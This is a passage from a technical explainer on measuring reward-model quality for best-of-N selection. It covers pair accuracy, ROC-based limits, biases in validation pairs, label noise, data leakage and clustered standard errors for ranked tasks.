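Wen and colleagues use the model to calculate a different ratio, the true reward of the selected responses divided by their scored reward. This equals ρ², or 35% for a pair accuracy of 70%. The system would get 59% of the gain available from perfect selection, but only about a third of the improvement in its own scores would be real.

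The model's estimates are optimistic largely because it assumes normal noise, under which most of the reward model's errors involve answers of similar quality. Such errors lower the quality of the chosen answer only slightly. For best-of-2 with a pair accuracy (a) of 70%, recovery under this assumption is 59%. If errors were equally common on close and lopsided pairs, recovery would be 2a − 1, or 40%. If they fell mostly on lopsided pairs, it would be lower still.

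In Landesberg's best-of-4 test, the correlation within prompts was 0.27, so the normal model would give a recovery of 27%. Measured recovery was lower, at 21.0%.

### When the normal model breaks

Under the normal model, the true quality of the pick rises with n whenever ρ is positive. Wen and colleagues tested this by training ten reward models on the same preference data, randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and used the others to pick from as many as 1,280 responses per prompt.

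The relationship between accuracy and the true-to-apparent reward ratio had outliers that the normal model didn't predict. Quality hardly fell as selection became stronger when the standard was the model trained on unaltered labels. But when the standard was a model trained with 15% of labels reversed, quality eventually fell for nearly all the other models, including some with similar accuracies. Independent normal noise can't produce this fall, so the errors must have had some other structure.

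Errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose a reward model has a pair accuracy of 70% and fits the normal model, except that one response in 100 gets an enormous bonus of random size, unrelated to its quality. Pair accuracy falls only slightly, to 69.6%, so an evaluator who checks just pairs would probably never notice the bonuses. But best-of-N picks a response with a bonus whenever the set contains one, and its choice is then no better than random. The chance that a set of $n$ responses contains no bonus is $0.99^n$, so recovery falls from 59% to 56% with four candidates, 50% with 16 and 22% with 100.

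Errors may also be concentrated among the highest-scored candidates. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *ROC-n-reroll* for questions whose answers are either right or wrong. They use the ROC curve, which shows the shares of correct and incorrect answers that would pass each possible score threshold. The area under this curve is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one (*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, 2026), which for a single question is the pair accuracy.

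Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N accuracy on a question depends only on how often the language model answers correctly and on the shape of the whole ROC curve, not just the area under it. Suppose a language model gets a question right 25% of the time, and two scorers sort its answers into a high band and a low band, with random scores inside each band. The strict scorer puts 55% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones in the high band, while the lenient scorer puts 95% and 45% there.

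| | Strict scorer | Lenient scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Correct pick, best-of-2 | 34% | 34% |
| Correct pick, best-of-4 | 48% | 40% |
| Correct pick, very large N | 79% | 41% |

With many candidates, the pick nearly always comes from the high band, so what matters is how many wrong answers are in there. If π is the share of answers that are correct and T′(0) is the slope of the ROC curve at its starting point, where the threshold is strictest, then best-of-N accuracy approaches

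$$\frac{\pi\,T'(0)}{\pi\,T'(0)+1-\pi}.$$

The slope is 11 for the strict scorer and 2.1 for the lenient one. Dorner and colleagues also found, on a question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, that scorers that performed similarly with few samples diverged as the number grew. They prove that results at small N don't, in general, determine results at large N. A developer who intends to use best-of-64 therefore can't rely on a good result from best-of-4.

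Perfect pair accuracy guarantees perfect accuracy on a set. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-N at any N. When pair accuracy is less than perfect, the guarantee weakens as the number of candidates grows.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, work out how quickly this happens. They measure success by win rate, the chance that the selected response is truly better than a fresh one from the same language model, with ties counting half. Let ε be the share of random pairs that the reward model orders wrongly. Best-of-N can make any particular response at most N times as likely as it would be in a single draw, so errors can be up to N times as common in comparisons that involve the pick. If the scores have no ties, the pick outscores a fresh response with probability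 N/(N+1). Putting the two facts together gives

$$\text{true win rate}\ \ge\ \frac{N}{N+1}-N\varepsilon.$$

With a pair accuracy of 95%, the guaranteed win rate is 60% at N = 4 but only 49% at N = 8, slightly below the 50% of a random choice. With 99%, it is 81% at N = 9 and 48% at N = 50. With 70%, it is below 50% at every N. These are worst cases, and a typical reward model should do much better. Sriraman and Block show that no other selection method can improve much on a well-tuned best-of-N in the worst case, because the limitation comes from the reward model's errors.

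A system can draw more samples without increasing this risk if it returns a random response from a fixed top fraction, for example one of the best eight out of 64, instead of always returning the highest-scored one. The worst-case error then depends on how small the fraction is and no longer grows with the number of samples.

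## Why might validation pairs misrepresent the candidates to be ranked?

The calculations so far assume that the validation pairs come from the same candidate sets the reward model has to rank, and that every label is correct. Few validation sets meet either condition. Their responses often come from other language models, some of their labels are wrong, and some of their pairs may overlap with the training data. Some of these differences make validation accuracy too high an estimate of effective accuracy, and others make it too low.

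### Large and small differences in quality

A reward model misorders a pair when its scoring errors are larger than the true difference in quality, so it makes fewer mistakes when one response is very good and the other very bad. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares learning from a set of true scores with learning from a version that spaces each prompt's scores evenly, which keeps the responses in the same order but widens the smallest gaps. Accuracy was substantially higher with even spacing, especially when training data were scarce, and it improved most on the pairs whose scores had been closest.

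Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model to grade how well a job candidate matches a job, from 1 to 5. The score is the average of the five grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. They didn't train the model on preference pairs, but like a reward model it scores each item separately. It put the better candidate first in 73.5% of pairs overall, but the figure was 87.64% for pairs with grades of 5 and 1 and only about 61% to 64% for pairs with adjacent grades.

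That overall figure depends on the mix of pairs. If the validation set contained only 5-against-1 pairs, the same model would score 88%, and if it contained only adjacent grades, it would score in the low sixties. A recruiter choosing among candidates who all deserve a 4 or a 5 should expect the lower figure. (Another language model supplied most of the grades, so these accuracies mainly show agreement with that model.)

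Reward models for speech quality follow the same pattern. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) divides pairs of recordings into equal-sized groups by the difference in their average human ratings. Even the best reward model got 40% or more of the pairs wrong in the group with the closest ratings, and error rates fell markedly as the difference grew.

One apparent exception, a drop in accuracy at the largest quality gap, could easily be chance. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports accuracies of 55.1%, 63.5%, 64.4% and 56.2% for side-by-side comparisons with quality gaps of one, two, three and four points. Only 53 pairs had a gap of four, so that accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points.

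Validation pairs often have larger quality gaps than the candidates in a ranked task. A dataset may pair a strong model's response with a weak model's, whereas best-of-N compares several attempts by one policy at the same prompt. Under the normal model of scores and noise that Wen and colleagues used, a reward model with 70% accuracy on validation pairs would have only 61% accuracy on pairs of candidates whose qualities vary half as much, if the scoring noise stayed the same.

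Validation accuracy would understate how well the reward model ranks the candidates if the answers in each validation pair were closer in quality than the candidates are. This could happen if a developer validated on several samples from one policy and then used the reward model to choose among answers from a mixture of strong and weak policies.

Some candidates are too close in quality to rank meaningfully. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives the example of a policy that answers a question with "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which are equally correct. A reward model scored them 7.719 and 7.469. One training method uses the highest- and lowest-scored responses in each group as a preference pair, so it would train the reward model to widen this gap, which the model could do only by learning something superficial about the wording. In a validation set, the label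 on such a pair would not reflect a difference in quality.

### Pairs made from the best and worst of N

Developers can also widen the gaps by the way they construct pairs. If they sample four responses to a prompt and pair the best with the worst, they leave out the comparisons between neighbours in the ranking. Under the normal model, a reward model that orders 70% of random pairs correctly would have these accuracies on different pairs from sets of four:

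| Pairs taken from each set | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best against worst | 83% |
| Best against a random other response | 74% |
| All six pairs | 70% |
| Best against second best | 64% |

Best-against-worst accuracy also rises with N, because the best and worst candidates in a larger sample are more extreme. It is about 91% for sets of eight and over 95% for sets of 16. Switching from best-and-worst-of-4 pairs to best-and-worst-of-16 pairs would therefore raise validation accuracy by more than 10 points without any improvement in the reward model.

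*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* analyses how this affects training. As N grows, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens, which makes the correct order easier to learn. But when N is large, nearly all best-against-worst pairs compare the very best kind of response with the very worst. If the rejected response is picked at random instead, nearly all pairs compare the very best kind with some other kind. In both cases, the dataset contains few comparisons between two middling responses.

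The paper tested this trade-off on synthetic data, with test pairs drawn evenly from all possible responses. The rejected response was chosen independently of the N candidates, which simplifies the mathematics. With few training pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On real prompts, a small N caught up with a large one but didn't overtake it.

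These findings are about training pairs, but the same gap in coverage should affect validation pairs, because developers often hold those out from the same dataset. If that dataset rarely compares two good responses, a reward model that can't tell which of two good responses is better will still score high on validation. Its accuracy then overstates how well it would rank candidates in a best-of-N system where most candidates are good.

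Discarding ties also makes the validation pairs easier than randomly selected pairs. In *What Is Missing* (2026), a judge rated language-model outputs on a numerical scale and gave most of them a 7, 8 or 9, so 42.78% of output pairs received equal ratings. Dropping these pairs removes many of the closest comparisons. If a careful annotator later ranks the same outputs without ties, the ranking will include those comparisons.

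### Wrong labels

Label errors usually work in the opposite direction. Suppose a reward model orders a share $a$ of pairs correctly, and a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong regardless of whether the model is right. The model and the label agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{measured accuracy}=a(1-e)+(1-a)e=\tfrac12+(1-2e)\big(a-\tfrac12\big).$$

If 20% of validation pairs are labelled wrongly, a reward model that is right 90% of the time has a measured accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. On ranked tasks of the same difficulty with correct labels, such as maths problems with known answers, its accuracy would be 90%, so validation accuracy would be 16 points too low.

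The second form of the equation shows that label errors shrink a model's lead over random guessing by a factor of 1 − 2e. With 20% wrong labels, even a perfect model would score only 80%. Two models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score 74% and 68%. Their order would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from 10 points to 6, making it harder to detect.

If we know the error rate, we can solve for the true accuracy:

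$$a=\frac{\text{measured accuracy}-e}{1-2e}.$$

InstructGPT's reward models had an accuracy of 69.6% on preference pairs from a new group of labelers. If InstructGPT's labelers are wrong on about 16% of pairs, as the earlier estimate from their agreement rate implies, the models' true accuracy is about 79%.

But that estimate treats every pair as equally hard to label. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the closer two responses are in quality, the more evenly labelers split. Most "wrong" labels therefore fall on close pairs, which are also the hardest for reward models.

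Correcting measured accuracy for the average rate of wrong labels can exaggerate how good a reward model is. Suppose half the pairs in a validation set are easy, and on these the model is right 98% of the time and 2% of the labels are wrong. The other half are close, and on these the model is right 66% of the time and 38% of the labels are wrong. On average, the model is right 82% of the time and 20% of the labels are wrong. Putting these averages into the formula gives a measured accuracy of 69%, but the measured accuracy would actually be 75%, because most of the wrong labels fall on close pairs, where the model is often wrong too. A developer who used the formula to correct that 75% for a 20% label error rate would calculate a true accuracy of 92% instead of 82%.

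Researchers often can't measure the error rate from the dataset itself. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of preference datasets at the time either used one rater per pair or published only the combined result. When a dataset gives only the majority's choice, a narrow vote looks the same as a unanimous one. Wang and colleagues attribute most of their ranker's mistakes on adjacent grades to ambiguity in the labels, which is plausible, but they don't report how often human experts disagreed on those pairs.

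The formula also fails if the reward model has learned the labelers' mistakes. For example, a language model might label both the training and the validation pairs, and pick the wrong response 20% of the time because it overrates confident writing. A reward model that reproduced all of its choices would have a validation accuracy of 100% but a true accuracy of 80%.

### Pairs from one ranking in both training and validation

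A ranking of several responses produces many pairs that share responses. In InstructGPT's longest rankings, for example, each of the nine responses appears in eight pairs. If a developer shuffles all the pairs and holds out a random 10%, nearly every response in the validation set will also appear in the training set. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test reaches the model during training.

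The training pairs may even determine the order of a held-out pair. If A beats B and B beats C in the training pairs, then A must beat C in any consistent ranking. With nine responses and 10% of pairs held out, the remaining pairs determine the order of about 73% of the held-out ones. A reward model that had only memorised the training rankings and guessed on the rest would score about 87%, even if it had learned nothing that helps on a new prompt. With four responses, the training pairs determine about 43% of the held-out ones, and the same model would score about 72%.

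Leakage makes validation accuracy too high. The remedy is to split the data by prompt, assigning each prompt to training or validation before turning its ranking into pairs. All the pairs from one ranking then stay in the same set. Copies and light rewordings of a prompt should also stay together, as should successive turns of one conversation, since their responses may be nearly identical.

Developers can also split the data by date. Wang and colleagues took their training and validation data from before the test period, because a deployed ranker always faces later jobs and candidates than those it trained on. The same prompt can still appear on both sides of a date split, so a developer may also need to check for repeated prompts.

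### Responses from other models

Even when the training and validation sets share no prompts, the responses in the dataset differ from the ones the policy will produce. Razin and colleagues measured the effect of this difference for a small policy, Pythia-2.8B. They used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset whose responses come from other language models. They trained five reward models, each with a different share of prompts for which they had replaced the dataset's responses with pairs sampled from the policy itself. A separate, high-quality reward model defined the correct order throughout, so random label errors can't explain the results.

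| Training prompts with the policy's own responses | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | 76.2% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | 58.7% | 61.6% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 66.0% |

A developer who validated on UltraFeedback responses would choose the first model, which is the worst of the five at ranking the policy's own responses. Its accuracy on UltraFeedback is 17.5 points higher than its accuracy on the policy's responses. Training on the policy's responses raises accuracy on them by about 7 points. The other 10 points of the gap are probably there because the policy's pairs are harder to rank, since even the model trained only on the policy's responses ranks 66.0% of those pairs correctly. That model's accuracy on UltraFeedback is 3 points lower than its accuracy on the policy's responses.

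Mixing the two sources worked well. When three-quarters of the prompts had the policy's own responses, the reward model came within half a point of the best accuracy on those responses and lost only 3 points on UltraFeedback.

### Length and polish

A reward model can also do well on validation pairs by learning a shortcut, meaning a feature that happens to go with the better response in that dataset. Length is the best-known example. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, counted how often the preferred response was the longer one in six public datasets:

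| Dataset | What the labels are about | Preferred response is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Helpfulness | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | Helpfulness | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Harmlessness | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 38% |
| RAIL | Harmlessness | 34% |

Always picking the longer response would score 59% on Anthropic Helpful and 34% on RAIL, where always picking the shorter one would score about 66%. If a reward model relies partly on length, its validation accuracy will overstate its accuracy on any ranked task where length and quality are unrelated. It could understate that accuracy if the model's length preference were reversed in the validation pairs but held in the ranked tasks.

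Polish is another possible shortcut. The RM-Bench benchmark, as *RightDiff* (2026) describes it, tests for this by restyling weaker responses to look more polished. In what appear to be results from the same benchmark, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a reward model that gets 90.8% of easy pairs right, 70.1% of normal pairs and 36.3% of hard ones. Random scores would get half of the hard pairs right, so the model must have been rewarding some feature that was more common in the worse responses. The average across the three levels is 65.7%, which is above chance and so hides the below-chance result on hard pairs.

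A shortcut that a reward model learns in training is hard to detect with validation pairs from the same dataset, because it works equally well on them. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a reward model may learn only coarse preferences about format or when to refuse, and miss subtler differences in truthfulness. Such a model could score well on validation pairs but fail to identify the one true answer among four well-formatted ones.

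### Validating on one dataset and ranking on another

Le and colleagues tested how well reward models perform when the prompts, responses and labelling rules all change together. They were studying weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems they can't fully check. They trained a small reward model on the dataset's own labels, used it to relabel a second batch of pairs, and trained a larger model on the new labels.

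The larger model, trained on HelpSteer3 in the simplest way, got 75.7% of held-out HelpSteer3 pairs right but only 54.4% of Anthropic Helpful pairs, although both datasets are about helpfulness. Switching datasets can also raise accuracy. A model trained on Anthropic Harmless scored 73.1% on held-out pairs from that dataset and 92.7% on PKU-SafeRLHF. For that kind of model, PKU-SafeRLHF must have easier pairs or more consistent labels, since unfamiliar data should not improve the model's judgement.

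Weak supervision explains only part of the difficulty. Le and colleagues also trained large reward models on each dataset's original labels. On a new dataset, these models were on average 5.2 points less accurate than models trained on that dataset. The datasets differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this study which difference caused the gap.

The same study provides evidence that pair accuracy and accuracy on ranked sets can agree. Le and colleagues compared three training methods by having the reward models choose the best of four UltraFeedback responses. The naive method trains the larger model on the weak model's labels. The confidence-based method encourages the larger model to make confident predictions even where it disagrees with those labels. The third, ANCHOR, penalises changes to the larger model's internal representations so that it keeps more of what it had already learned.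 The table shows these results alongside each model's accuracy on held-out pairs from its own training dataset.

| Training dataset | Method | Accuracy on own held-out pairs | Pair accuracy on UltraFeedback | Top-1 accuracy, best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Naive | 75.7% | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | Confidence-based | 71.9% | 70.5% | 47.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | ANCHOR | 77.6% | 72.1% | 48.9% |
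| Anthropic Helpful | Naive | 72.6% | 70.3% | 44.2% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Confidence-based | 71.7% | 70.5% | 44.2% |
| Anthropic Helpful | ANCHOR | 72.9% | 70.7% | 45.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Naive | 76.7% | 76.4% | 53.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Confidence-based | 75.9% | 75.5% | 52.8% |
| UltraFeedback | ANCHOR | 77.8% | 77.4% | 55.5% |

Within each training dataset, pair accuracy on UltraFeedback ranks the three methods in the same order as top-1 accuracy. Across all nine models, the two measures agree on which model is better in 33 of 36 comparisons, and the three exceptions involve models whose pair accuracies differ by less than a point. This agreement is strong, but the conditions favoured it because both measures used responses from the same dataset.

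Accuracy on a model's own held-out pairs is less reliable. ANCHOR is the best method for all three training datasets, and it also has the highest accuracy on these pairs. But among models trained on HelpSteer3, the naive method scores nearly 4 points higher than the confidence-based one on held-out pairs and 2 points lower on top-1 accuracy. The ANCHOR models trained on HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback also score almost the same on their own held-out pairs, 77.6% and 77.8%, yet the UltraFeedback model picks the best of four UltraFeedback responses 6.6 points more often. When both models are tested on UltraFeedback pairs, their accuracy differs by 5.3 points.

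## What goes wrong when the tasks differ in size or are few?

Le and colleagues gave every reward model four candidates per prompt, so each prompt counted equally in their results. In many other collections of ranked tasks, the number of responses varies by prompt. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine responses, and RMB's lists contain three to six. When sizes vary, two evaluators can average the same scores differently and rank different reward models first.

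### Averaging over tasks or over pairs

Suppose a test has 30 ranked tasks, 20 with three candidates and 10 with eight. Two reward models, A and B, have these within-set pair accuracies:

| | Tasks | Total pairs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates | 20 | 60 | 80% | 65% |
| Eight candidates | 10 | 280 | 60% | 70% |
| Task-weighted average | | | 73% | 67% |
| Pair-weighted average | | | 64% | 69% |

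A set of eight contains 28 pairs and a set of three contains 3, so the larger tasks supply 82% of the pairs even though they are a third of the tasks. Model A leads by 7 points if every task counts equally, but Model B leads by 6 if every pair does.

The task-weighted average is the chance that the model gets a pair right if we first pick a task at random and then a random pair within it. It suits a system in which each task is one user's request, since drawing more answers to a request doesn't make that request nine times as important. Ouyang and colleagues did the equivalent in training by averaging the loss over all the pairs from each prompt.

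The pair-weighted average is the chance that the reward model gets a pair right if we pick the pair at random from all 340. That is the relevant number if a developer will use the pair labels themselves, for example to train another model. If the developer labeled every pair in every set, Model A would get 124 of the 340 wrong and Model B would get 105 wrong.

Neither average is much use if the test's mix of task sizes differs from the system's. For a developer whose system always draws eight answers, the relevant result is the second row of the table, where B leads by 10 points. B is ahead whenever the larger tasks get more than 60% of the weight. Weighting by the number of candidates would give them 57% and put A ahead by less than a point, so a single average here mostly reflects the choice of weights.

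Giving every task the same number of candidates only partly solves the problem, because evaluations usually exclude tied pairs. A HelpSteer prompt with four rated responses can have three to six usable pairs, or none if all the ratings are equal. In the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, a prompt has 31 usable pairs if one of its 32 responses is correct and 256 if 16 are.

### Top-1 accuracy in sets of different sizes

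When set sizes are mixed, pair accuracy has the advantage that its expected value doesn't depend on size, as long as the same policy generates all the candidates in the same way. A random pair from a set of eight is then no different from a random pair from a set of three.

Exact-order accuracy doesn't have this property. A model that puts eight answers in the right order has also put every three of them in the right order, but the reverse isn't true. Top-1 accuracy usually falls with size too, because every extra candidate is another chance for a wrong answer to get the highest score. (It can rise for an unusual model, such as Model 2 in the earlier example with four answers.)

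If a reward model scores the best answer above any given loser 70% of the time, whatever the size of the set, the estimate with shifted bell curves gives it a top-1 accuracy of 56% on sets of three and 30% on sets of eight. Using the same 70% for both sizes exaggerates the drop a little, since the best of eight answers tends to stand out more than the best of three. On the 30-task test, the model's top-1 accuracy would be 47%. With 10 small tasks and 20 large ones instead, it would be 39%.

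The chance level also depends on the mix. Random scores pick the best answer a third of the time from three candidates and an eighth of the time from eight, so the chance level on the 30 tasks is

$$\frac{20\times\frac13+10\times\frac18}{30}=26\%.$$

Using the average set size understates the chance level for picking the best candidate. The tasks have 4.7 candidates on average, which gives 1/4.7, or 21%. For exact-order accuracy, the chance level is 11%, almost all of it from the sets of three.

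Modrzejewski and Radzikowski test whether reward models respond to the prompt at all. They score each response under its own prompt and under several wrong ones, and count how often its own prompt gives the highest score. Random scores would succeed 20% of the time in the version with four wrong prompts and 25% in the version with three, so an accuracy of 22% would be slightly above chance in the first and below it in the second.

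### Making different sizes comparable

The simplest fix is to report results separately for each task size, along with the number of tasks and the chance level. This would show that A does better on the small tasks and B on the large ones. The drawback is that each group has few tasks, and top-1 accuracy on 10 tasks can only change in steps of 10 points.

A second option is to correct for chance. If $c$ is the chance level, the corrected accuracy is

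$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-c}{1-c},$$

which is 0 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones at any size. But the correction only fixes those two endpoints. The model with top-1 accuracies of 56% and 30% has corrected accuracies of 34% and 20%, so it still appears much worse on sets of eight. Chance correction is useful for checking whether a model has learned anything, but it doesn't make scores at different sizes equivalent.

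Random subsets of a common size work better. A set of eight answers contains 56 subsets of three. The evaluator can use the existing scores to find the model's pick in each subset, then average the 56 results. Every task then has a top-1 accuracy for a choice among three. Pair accuracy doesn't change, because each pair appears in the same number of subsets. The 56 results still count as one task, since they all come from the same eight answers.

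This method measures how well the model chooses among three answers, but a developer planning best-of-8 needs to know how well it chooses among eight. Expanding a set of three to eight requires generating and labelling more answers. The method also requires a full ranking. If the evaluator knows only which of the eight answers is best, the winner is unknown in the 35 of 56 three-answer subsets that leave that answer out. Keeping the best answer and drawing two others at random avoids this problem, but makes the subsets easier than ordinary sets of three, because the winner has beaten seven other answers instead of two.

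Evaluators can also keep only tasks of the same size. HelpSteer's validation data contain 503 prompts with between one and four rated responses, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use only the 378 with exactly four. This makes the tasks easier to compare but discards a quarter of the prompts, which matters if those prompts differ from the rest.

Pair accuracy may well differ between small and large sets, because the size of a set often goes with its difficulty. A developer might draw more answers to hard questions, or remove duplicates, which leaves fewer candidates on easy prompts where the policy keeps giving the same answer. In the 30-task example, Model A's pair accuracy is 20 points lower on the larger sets. If the candidates came from the same policy in the same way, set size alone couldn't cause this, so either the large tasks are harder for A in some other respect or the difference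 is due to chance.

Random subsets help separate the effects of size and difficulty on top-1 accuracy. The evaluator can draw random subsets of three answers from the large tasks and compare accuracy on them with accuracy on the original sets of three. Any systematic difference that remains must come from the prompts or the answers. A cleaner design is to generate eight answers to every prompt, then cut a random selection of the sets down to three.

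### Pairs from one task are not independent

The 10 large tasks supply 280 pairs, but these hold less information than 280 pairs from separate prompts would, because the 28 pairs in each task come from only eight scores. If a reward model greatly overrates the worst of eight answers, that single mistake can make seven pairs wrong.

Valz and McLeod, in *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall's τ*, offer a neat way to work out how much less for random scores. Go through the candidates from best to worst and count how many better candidates each one outscores. The first can't outscore any. The second can outscore 0 or 1, the third 0, 1 or 2, and the j-th anything from 0 to j − 1. With random scores, each possible count is equally likely, and the counts are independent of each other. A count that is equally likely to take any of j consecutive values has a variance of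 (j² − 1)/12. The counts add up to Q, the number of misordered pairs, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{j^2-1}{12}=\frac{n(n-1)(2n+5)}{72}.$$

Kendall's tau equals 1 − 4Q/(n(n−1)), which gives the variance listed in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation*:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tau)=\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}.$$

Pair accuracy is (τ + 1)/2, so its variance is a quarter of this. If the n(n−1)/2 pairs were independent coin flips, the variance of pair accuracy would be 1/(2n(n−1)). Dividing one by the other gives

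$$\frac{\text{actual variance}}{\text{variance with independent pairs}}=\frac{2n+5}{9}.$$

| Candidates | Pairs | Variance ratio | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 28 | 2.3 | 12 |
| 16 | 120 | 4.1 | 29 |
| 32 | 496 | 7.7 | 65 |

The 28 pairs from eight candidates carry as much information as 12 independent pairs. This affects how surprising a good result is. If the pairs were independent, getting 20 of 28 right would be enough to reject random scoring at the usual 5% level. For a single set of eight, the exact distribution requires 23. (The Encyclopedia of Mathematics recommends the normal approximation to tau only for more than 10 items, so I counted the possible orders.)

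The loss is greater when the evaluator knows only the winner, because the winner's score appears in every pair counted. Valz and McLeod also give a correction for ties, and applying it to one winner and n − 1 tied losers gives a ratio of (n + 1)/3. The three winner-against-loser pairs in a set of four therefore carry as much information as 1.8 independent pairs, and the seven in a set of eight carry as much as 2.3.

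*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals written by language models, has a similar structure. For each of 200 sets of scientific literature, it compares every pair of four proposals, which makes 1,200 pairs in total, and it estimates each model's Bradley-Terry strength from the results. Resampling all six pairs from a set together gave confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling pairs individually. Random rankings would widen the intervals by a factor of √(5/3), or about 29%, because each strength depends mainly on three comparisons per set that share a proposal. The models' ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples, so the dependence between pairs affected only the width of the intervals.

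If every task is equally hard, the normal model of scores and quality implies that the ratio for sets of eight falls from 2.3 for a reward model at chance to 2.1 at 70% pair accuracy and 1.4 at 90%. The ratio is much higher when accuracy varies between tasks. A model with a pair accuracy of 90% on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half still averages 70%, but its ratio is about 7, so the 28 pairs in a set of eight carry only as much information as about 4 independent pairs. Nobody knows in advance how much a model's accuracy varies between tasks, so evaluators should estimate the uncertainty from the results rather than from a formula.

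### Standard errors that treat the task as the unit

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger population. The standard error then measures how much the result would typically vary from sample to sample. When questions come in related groups, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which assumes that the groups are independent of each other but not that the questions within a group are.

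For ranked tasks, the cluster is the task. The task-weighted average is easy to handle because each task already has one number, its pair accuracy $a_t$. With $T$ tasks and an average of $\bar a$,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{task-weighted}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}{T(T-1)}}.$$

For the pair-weighted average $\bar a_{\text{pair}}$, Miller's formula simplifies to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{pair-weighted}}=\frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_t m_t^2\,(a_t-\bar a_{\text{pair}})^2},$$

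where $m_t$ is the number of pairs in task $t$ and $M$ is the total number of pairs. A task with many pairs and an unusual accuracy can dominate the sum.

Miller compared clustered standard errors with naive ones on three public evaluations, using results from Anthropic's models. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, which averages about three questions per passage. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

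In the 30-task example, under the normal model, the 7-point gap in task-weighted accuracy has a standard error of about 6 points, and the 6-point gap in pair-weighted accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, so neither gap is much larger than its standard error. Both standard errors assume that tasks of the same size are equally hard and that the two reward models' errors are unrelated. A's lead on small tasks and B's lead on large ones are each about 1.7 standard errors, so this pattern could also be due to chance.

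If a model scores at random, the variance of its pair accuracy is almost five times as large on a set of three as on a set of eight. If a model were equally accurate at both sizes, we could give the larger sets more weight and estimate the same quantity with less noise. But if accuracy depends on size, as it seems to for A, this weighting would also change what the average measures.

### Resampling whole tasks

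The alternative to a formula is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For the 30-task example, the procedure is:

1. Draw 30 tasks at random from the 30, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the candidates of each drawn task together and recalculate the accuracy.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

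The number of large tasks will vary between resamples. If the developer fixed the mix at 20 and 10 on purpose, it's better to resample the two groups separately.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, where a formula gives the same answer. It is more helpful when the calculation has several steps. For example, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski resample whole prompts and redo their selection of responses in each resample, because changing the prompts also changes which responses are selected.

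Tasks are sometimes related. RMB can build several lists from one prompt, and a coding benchmark may take many tasks from the same software project. The evaluator should then resample whole prompts or projects instead of individual tasks, which can change the conclusions considerably. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of how much chance contributes to leaderboard positions, sorts models into tiers by how clearly the data separate them. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether language models can fix real software bugs, the top tier has 13 models when the study resamples individual tasks and 4 when it resamples whole projects.

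The leading tier shrank to four models even though clustering usually widens intervals. This may be because the differences between models are more consistent across projects than across single tasks. But intervals from a small number of clusters can be too narrow, so the tier of four isn't necessarily more reliable than the larger one.

### How little 30 tasks can show

If a reward model picks the best candidate in 15 of 30 tasks, its top-1 accuracy is 50% and the standard error is

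$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}=0.091,$$

or about 9 points. The 95% interval runs from 32% to 68%. That excludes the 26% chance level, so the model is probably better than random, but the data fit both a mediocre model and a fairly good one.

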